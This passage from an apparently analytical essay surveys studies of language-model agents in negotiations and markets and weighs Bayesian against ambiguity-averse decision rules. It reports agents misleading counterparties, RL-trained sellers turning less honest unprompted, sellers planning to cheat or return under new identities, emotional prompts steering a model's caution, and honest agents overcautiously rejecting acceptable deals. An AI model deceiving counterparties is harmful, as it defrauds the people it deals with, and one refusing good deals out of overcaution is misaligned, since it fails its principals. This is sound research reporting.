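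The Bayesian that lost 10,000 rounds had no hypothesis in its prior that its opponent could predict it. If an agent has that hypothesis and is free to leave, that alone may be enough to protect it. Suppose it starts with a 1 per cent probability that its opponent can predict it and a 99 per cent probability that the opponent is tossing a fair coin. After seven losses in a row, it will think prediction is the more likely explanation, and it can stop playing.

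A firm that inspects deliveries can't simply stop, so it needs to randomise. It could let a separate program draw the deliveries to inspect and give the agent no power to change the list. The supplier also must not be able to reproduce the draw. If the supplier knows the program's random seed, the program is as predictable as the Bayesian in matching pennies.

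## Evidence from language-model agents in negotiations and markets

Firms have begun to let language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, bargain for them. Liang and Xu note in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) that Walmart uses agents from the company Pactum for small contracts with thousands of suppliers. Researchers cannot find a prior or a set of priors by inspecting such an agent, so they have to infer how it loses from what it offers, accepts and says.

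In the experiments so far, language-model agents seem to lose more through ordinary mistakes than by believing false claims or turning down good deals out of excessive caution. An agent may bargain weakly, give too much weight to the other side's opening offer, or make arithmetic errors, and these mistakes have little to do with how it handles uncertainty.

### Whether lies about price pay off

In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen had five models each bargain against a copy of itself over cheap groceries. For a kilogram of rice, for example, the seller's lowest acceptable price was between $1.20 and $2.10, and the rice was worth between $2.10 and $3.00 to the buyer. In each of up to six rounds, both sides sent a message and a price. As soon as the buyer's bid reached the seller's asking price, they traded at the midpoint of the two. In some trials both agents knew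 each other's limits, and in others one agent knew both limits while the other knew only the range.

If the seller's limit is $1.60 and the buyer's is $2.60, they have a surplus of $1 to divide. In theory, a seller that knows both limits can hold out for a price near $2.60. But when the models negotiated, the side that knew less got more of the surplus. The table shows each side's percentage of the surplus over 80 trials per condition.

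| Model | Buyer, when both know the limits | Buyer, when only the seller knows | Seller, when only the buyer knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52 | 70 | 68 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56 | 69 | 64 |
| GPT-5.2 | 53 | 66 | 62 |
| GPT-5.5 | 50 | 59 | 67 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56 | 58 | 64 |

A buyer with 70 per cent of the surplus would pay $1.90 for the rice in the example.

The informed agents tried to mislead. GPT-5.2, as a judge that could see both limits, scored each conversation for honesty and credulity from 0 to 4, with 2 as neutral. When only one side knew both limits, that side averaged between 1.0 and 1.3 for honesty, where 1 means misleading but technically true. The uninformed side averaged between 2.2 and 2.7 for credulity, so it was slightly too trusting. When neither side knew the other's limit, most agents scored below 2 for credulity, which means they were mildly sceptical.

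This credulity did not determine the price, since Sonnet's uninformed buyers were the most trusting of the five but took the largest share. Miceli-Barone and colleagues think the informed side was anchored, meaning it drifted towards an ambitious offer from the other side. One possible reason is that an informed agent can work out the even split and aims for it, whereas an uninformed one starts from the best price it can imagine.

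The game also limits how much a credulous buyer can lose. The buyer knows what the rice is worth to it, so a lie about the seller's costs can only persuade it to give up part of its gain. These results therefore provide little evidence of how the same models would fare against a seller who hides a fault, as with the used car.

### Losses by the agent's own figures

An agent can also accept a deal that is bad according to its own instructions. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, by reinforcement learning, which strengthens rewarded behaviour. The reward was the model's share of the surplus. They trained some copies as buyers and others as sellers, using two versions of the method, and tested them against untrained opponents.

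Trained buyers increased their share of the surplus by 34 to 37 percentage points against uninformed sellers. Trained sellers raised the price by 35 per cent of the surplus with one version and 47 per cent with the other. Honesty also fell, by about 0.35 points for buyers and up to 0.72 for sellers, although nobody had rewarded the models for lying.

With one version of the training, sellers obtained an average price higher than the item's value to the buyer. This is exploitation by almost any definition, but neither a better prior nor a wider set of priors would have helped the buyer, because its instructions included the item's value and it only had to compare that value with the price.

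When one model learned both roles by playing against itself, its messages stayed bland and polite, but its offers went past the other side's limit. It doesn't seem to have relied on persuasion. This training also reduced the number of deals, and in some conditions the two sides together lost up to 14 per cent of the available surplus.

Untrained models make similar mistakes. Liang and Xu ran 9,840 supply contract negotiations using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The seller makes a product for $30 a unit, and the buyer resells it for $60. The buyer knows whether average demand is 80 units or 40, while the seller considers both equally likely. The two sides take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment, for up to ten rounds, and each side has instructions to reject any contract that would lose it money.

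In the main experiment, where each model played itself, the strongest model from each company never accepted a losing contract. The middle tier did so in 0.6 per cent of negotiations and the weakest tier in 19.2 per cent. Most of the failures came from two models that do not reason step by step before answering. GPT-4o-mini failed in 36.2 per cent of its negotiations and Qwen2.5-14B in 20 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is in the same tier but does reason first, failed in 2.9 per cent.

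Buyers made more of these mistakes than sellers, even though they had the private information. The seller only has to check that the payment covers its costs, but the buyer has to estimate how many units it will sell under uncertain demand. In 109 of 138 losing contracts, the buyer agreed to pay more than its expected revenue. A separate program that calculates the profit before anyone signs would catch these errors, and Liang and Xu recommend one for the weaker models. Switching from expected utility to maxmin would not help if the agent used the same wrong numbers.

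### Anchors, patience and stronger models

Even when a deal benefits both sides, the weaker bargainer gets less. Liang and Xu compared their models with an equilibrium in which each side best-responds to the other and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. The agents knew how fast each side's profits would shrink with each round of delay. If the buyer's profit shrinks by 60 per cent a round and the seller's by 10 per cent, the buyer should get only about 13 per cent of the surplus, because it loses more by waiting. In the models' negotiations, the buyer got 40 per cent. With the rates reversed, the buyer should get about 91 per cent, but it got 71 per cent.

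The models therefore tended towards an even split, and the side with more bargaining power did not fully use that power. They also took about three rounds to agree, compared with 1.25 in the equilibrium. Sellers that made the first offer proposed 60.5 units on average, close to the average of high and low demand. In the equilibrium, only a high-demand buyer accepts the seller's first offer, so the buyer's reply reveals whether its demand is high or low.

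Bold opening offers worked well when the strongest models from three companies played each other. Google's Gemini 3 Pro often opened by claiming 82 to 92 per cent of the surplus, and it took 67 per cent as a buyer and 48 per cent as a seller. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max tended to respond passively as a seller and kept just 27 per cent. Gemini's results as a buyer were the furthest of the three from the Bayesian equilibrium, because it took more than its equilibrium share. An agent that played its equilibrium strategy might therefore have earned less against these opponents than one that made large demands.

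Liang and Xu also ran a version in which the agents could exchange only numbers. OpenAI's models still tended to favour sellers and Alibaba's still favoured buyers. Since the agents couldn't make false claims, credulity can't explain these differences. Language did have some effect. Without it, agreement fell from 98.9 to 96.4 per cent and the split shifted for four of the nine models.

Words may matter more in open-ended talks. Liang and Xu cite a competition run by Vaccaro and colleagues (2026), in which 286 people wrote instructions for agents used in 182,812 negotiations. Both the instructions and a warm tone had a large effect on the results.

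Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested bargaining over real belongings. Anthropic, which makes Claude, gave 69 of its employees a $100 budget each and had Claude interview them about what they wanted to buy and sell. Claude agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals without consulting anyone. In the market whose deals people carried out, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

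That market used only Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model. In two parallel markets, each person had an even chance of getting the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. People with Opus made about two more deals on average than people with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are large, since the median price was $12. Opus sold one broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. Anthropic cautions that Opus may have picked better opportunities, which would exaggerate its effect on prices.

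The people with Haiku didn't seem to notice. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated their deals 4.06 on average, and people with Opus rated theirs 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference to prices once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices that aggressive sellers had set.

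A weak bargainer can gain from every trade it makes, so its weakness shows only in its regret or in the counterparty's extra profit.

A stronger model does not always win. Qwen3-Max was a poor seller despite being one of the most capable models in the study, although within OpenAI's range, GPT-5.2 took a larger share than GPT-5-mini in either role. A firm would therefore have to test the particular pair of models in the roles they will play.

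### Buying from sellers that can cheat

Markets where buyers can't judge quality are a better test of credulity, because a buyer who trusts the wrong seller can end up worse off than if they had bought nothing. For instance, a driver with a noisy engine relies on a mechanic both to diagnose the problem and to fix it. Erlei and Meub simulated a market for such services in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), with GPT-5.1 playing four sellers and four buyers.

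Each buyer has a big or a small problem, with equal probability, and doesn't know which. Solving it is worth $10. An expensive treatment costs the seller $6 and solves either problem, while a cheap one costs $2 and solves only the small one. Each seller posts a price for each treatment, and each buyer then picks a seller or stays out and gets $1.60. Without any rules, a seller can provide the cheap treatment and charge for the expensive one. A buyer that expects this, at a higher price of P, expects to gain

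1/2 × 10 − P = 5 − P

so it should stay out if P is above $3.40.

In one-round markets, sellers with no stated objective posted average prices of about $5 and $8 and always intended to cheat. A buyer who took part would have lost about $3 on average. None did, which was the right choice whether they reasoned like the suspicious Bayesian or were simply cautious.

Another version, in which a seller can charge only for the treatment it provides, helps to tell the two apart because the seller's prices show which treatment is more profitable. At average prices of about $4 and $7, the seller makes $2 on the cheap treatment and $1 on the expensive one. A buyer should therefore expect the cheap one, which is worth 5 − 4 = $1 to it, and stay out, but every buyer went in.

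When Erlei and Meub told the sellers to maximise their own income, the prices were about $5 and $9. Both treatments earned the seller $3, which in theory removes its reason to cheat. Honest treatment would have been worth $3 to the buyer, but no buyer entered the market. These sellers did intend to cheat, so refusing was the better choice. But the two cases suggest that the buyers considered how high the prices were and not how they affected the seller's incentives.

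This habit made the buyers easier to exploit over 16 rounds. Prices fell as sellers competed, and most buyers took part after the first few rounds. The sellers kept cheating nearly every time unless they were instructed to care about the buyer. In the markets without rules, buyers paid $3.95 to $4.66 on average. At those prices, a buyer could expect to gain roughly $0.30 to $1.10 from a cheating seller, less than the $1.60 for staying out.

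Buyers' actual earnings varied much more, from $0.87 to $2.87 a round. Prices and cheating can't account for such a wide spread, so luck in how many buyers had small problems may have contributed. The results don't show clearly whether recognising sellers from earlier rounds helped buyers. When sellers had instructions to maximise their own income, buyers who could recognise them earned less than buyers who couldn't ($0.87 compared with $2.50). When sellers had no stated objective, buyers who could recognise them earned more ($2.87 compared with $1.61).

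Human buyers in an earlier laboratory experiment with almost the same rules did no better. They earned $1.21 a round when they couldn't recognise sellers and $0.94 when they could, so they too would have earned more on average by staying out of the market. GPT-5.1 was therefore not unusually gullible by human standards. A liability rule that forced sellers to solve the problem brought every buyer into the one-round market and left them better off than if they had stayed out.

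Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, studied an online shop in which GPT-4o played both the buyers and the sellers. Buyers saw the advertised quality and the seller's past ratings, but not the true quality. The platform fixed the prices so that a seller made $4 by selling a good product honestly and $6 by passing off a bad one as good, in which case the buyer lost $4.

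Before acting, sellers answered questions about their plans. All of them planned to cheat near the end, when bad ratings would no longer hurt them, and 63 per cent planned to return under a new identity. The questions may have prompted some of these plans, but the sellers did sell fakes in about 13 per cent of transactions.

Lei and colleagues changed the sellers' incentives rather than making the buyers more suspicious. A seller could stake $8 on its claim about a product, and a buyer could challenge the claim for $1 and collect the stake if it was false. Losing the stake turned a cheating seller's $6 profit into a $2 loss. The share of fakes fell to 3 per cent, and buyers' total gains rose from $776 to $1,485.

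Most of that increase didn't come from preventing fraud. In the original market, an average of 46 fakes at $4 each cost buyers only about $183. When stakes were available, sellers offered more good products and buyers bought more in total, so the original market probably lost more from trades that mistrust prevented than from fraud. The evidence is thin, though, because the experiment used one fairly old model and five runs per condition. When Lei and colleagues put sellers under pressure from a price war, stakes barely reduced the number of fakes.

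### Knowing whom to distrust

A suspicious agent needs to identify a hostile counterparty and then act on what it has learned. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) tested these two steps separately. Five parties, such as a company, a ministry and a local community, negotiate over a project. A deal has to settle five issues and needs four of the five votes. One party secretly wants the talks to fail. The same parties play 20 consecutive games, and after each game every agent scores its trust in each of the others.

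One of the scoring methods is a simple Bayesian rule. The model counts the good and bad things another party did, and a program turns the counts into a trust score. The program uses the formula the Bayesian agent used to predict heads in matching pennies, but gives less weight to older evidence. In the other methods, the model scores the parties against either a fixed list of criteria or criteria it chooses itself.

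Sarker and colleagues focused on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast. In their main setting, agents gave the saboteur the lowest trust score in at least 82 per cent of assessments by the fifth game, whichever method they used. But having the scores did not significantly increase the number of deals. Between 47 and 65 per cent of games still ended without a deal, although every game had at least one that all four honest parties could have accepted and passed without the saboteur.

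The agents also needed instructions on how to use the scores. With these, Grok's agreement rate rose by 9 to 23 percentage points compared with agents without trust scores. To check that the instructions hadn't simply produced better scores, Sarker and colleagues gave agents with the instructions scores that Grok agents had formed without them. In one setting, agreement under the Bayesian scoring rule rose from 35.5 to 66 per cent. Random scores with the same instructions produced no significant gain. Gemini judged the other agents more accurately than Grok did but benefited much less.

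Some of the failures came from overcaution. Honest agents that trusted a proposer still rejected acceptable terms because they hoped for better ones. Others voted no because they assumed the saboteur's vote would block the deal anyway, even though their own votes could have passed it. By contrast, some models that answered without reasoning first often accepted less than their stated minimum.

A Bayesian agent chooses its actions using its updated beliefs, so learning that someone is hostile changes how it weighs its options. A language model, however, may correctly describe a supplier as untrustworthy and still negotiate without taking that into account.

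### Choosing between known and unknown odds

Only a few studies test how language models respond to ambiguity itself. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) gave a small open model, Qwen3-4B, a choice between a bet with a known 50 per cent chance of winning and a bet with unknown odds. The model strongly preferred the known odds. In choices between a sure amount and a bet with known odds, it almost always picked the option with the higher average payoff.

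This looks like ambiguity aversion, but the test was weak. The two bets offered the same prize, so the model could take the known odds without giving up any prize money. A Bayesian agent would make the same choice if it put its chances in the unknown bet at 49 per cent, and could make it at 50 per cent. Ellsberg's second pair of bets is designed to rule out this explanation. A counterparty would also want to know how much the model would give up for known odds, for example whether it would still choose them if the unknown bet paid $110 instead of $100.

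The preference was not very stable either. A prompt that told the model to feel sad made it slightly more averse to unknown odds, whereas adding a signal for sadness directly to its internal activity made it less averse. Prompts that induced fear had a much larger effect on ordinary gambles, making the model refuse almost all of them, including very good ones. Tak and colleagues put the emotional text in the model's prompt, but if similar text in a supplier's message worked as well, the supplier could choose how cautious the agent was.

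Older results suggest that instructions can shift such attitudes only slightly towards expected utility. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, put classic psychology questions to 12 models, most now several generations old. The stronger models reasoned about probabilities more accurately, and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten questions about beliefs correctly. But the stronger models' preferences were also more like people's than the weaker models' were. Claude 3 Opus gave the typical human answer, which broke the rules of expected utility, to four of the six preference questions, compared with one for the earlier Claude 2. Telling the models to think like a rational investor who maximises expected utility made their answers modestly more rational.

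*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) offered models contracts to accept or decline, with payoffs that depended on whether they could do the work. Given the models' own estimates of their chances of success, their decisions were roughly consistent with maximizing expected utility with some risk aversion. A Bayesian agent behaves similarly, so a model that refuses a favourable contract need not be ambiguity-averse.

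### What a direct comparison would need

No published experiment seems to have tested a maxmin agent and a Bayesian agent, both built on a language model, against the same counterparties. The closest is the infra-Bayesian experiment by Aryal and colleagues, which used simple learning algorithms instead of language models. Liang and Xu's Bayesian benchmark describes how two ideal players would treat each other, so it doesn't show how a Bayesian agent would do against Gemini.

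Existing tests can't easily fill the gap, because the two rules lead to the same or nearly the same result in many of their deals. For example, a buyer of rice in the final round of the bargaining game may face a seller that asks for exactly its lowest acceptable price, which could be anything from $1.20 to $2.10. A maxmin buyer bids $2.10 to be sure of a deal. A Bayesian buyer that thinks every price in the range is equally likely also bids $2.10 if the rice is worth at least $2.55 to it. If the rice is worth $2.40, the Bayesian buyer bids $2.00 and gains 53.3 cents on average, while the maxmin buyer gains 52.5 cents. Differences in bargaining skill would hide a difference of less than a cent.

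A better test would use goods whose value depends on something the seller knows, as with the used car. To keep skill constant, the same language model could read each offer and estimate the probabilities, both as single figures and as ranges. A short program would then apply either the Bayesian or the ambiguity-averse rule. The test should include two Bayesian agents, one that takes the seller's motives into account and one that doesn't.

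Experiments that compare ambiguity-averse and Bayesian agents should include some honest counterparties, because otherwise an agent that refuses every deal will look best. Other counterparties should be free to write contracts with hidden terms, send ambiguous messages and offer to reverse earlier trades, since these are the main ways to exploit a maxmin agent. The experimenters would also need to train a separate seller against each agent, because a fixed set of sellers would miss weaknesses that appear only when someone looks for them. They should report missed gains alongside losses and include cases in which the truth lies outside the agents' priors.

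Collecting enough data should be affordable. In the used-car example, the suspicious Bayesian gained $31 more per offer than the maxmin buyer. An experiment with about 2,600 offers per agent would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the 5 per cent significance level. Liang and Xu ran nearly four times as many negotiations in total. Training the sellers would cost more. Miceli-Barone and colleagues' main training runs each took up to 192 hours of processor time on specialised AI chips to train a small model to bargain over groceries.
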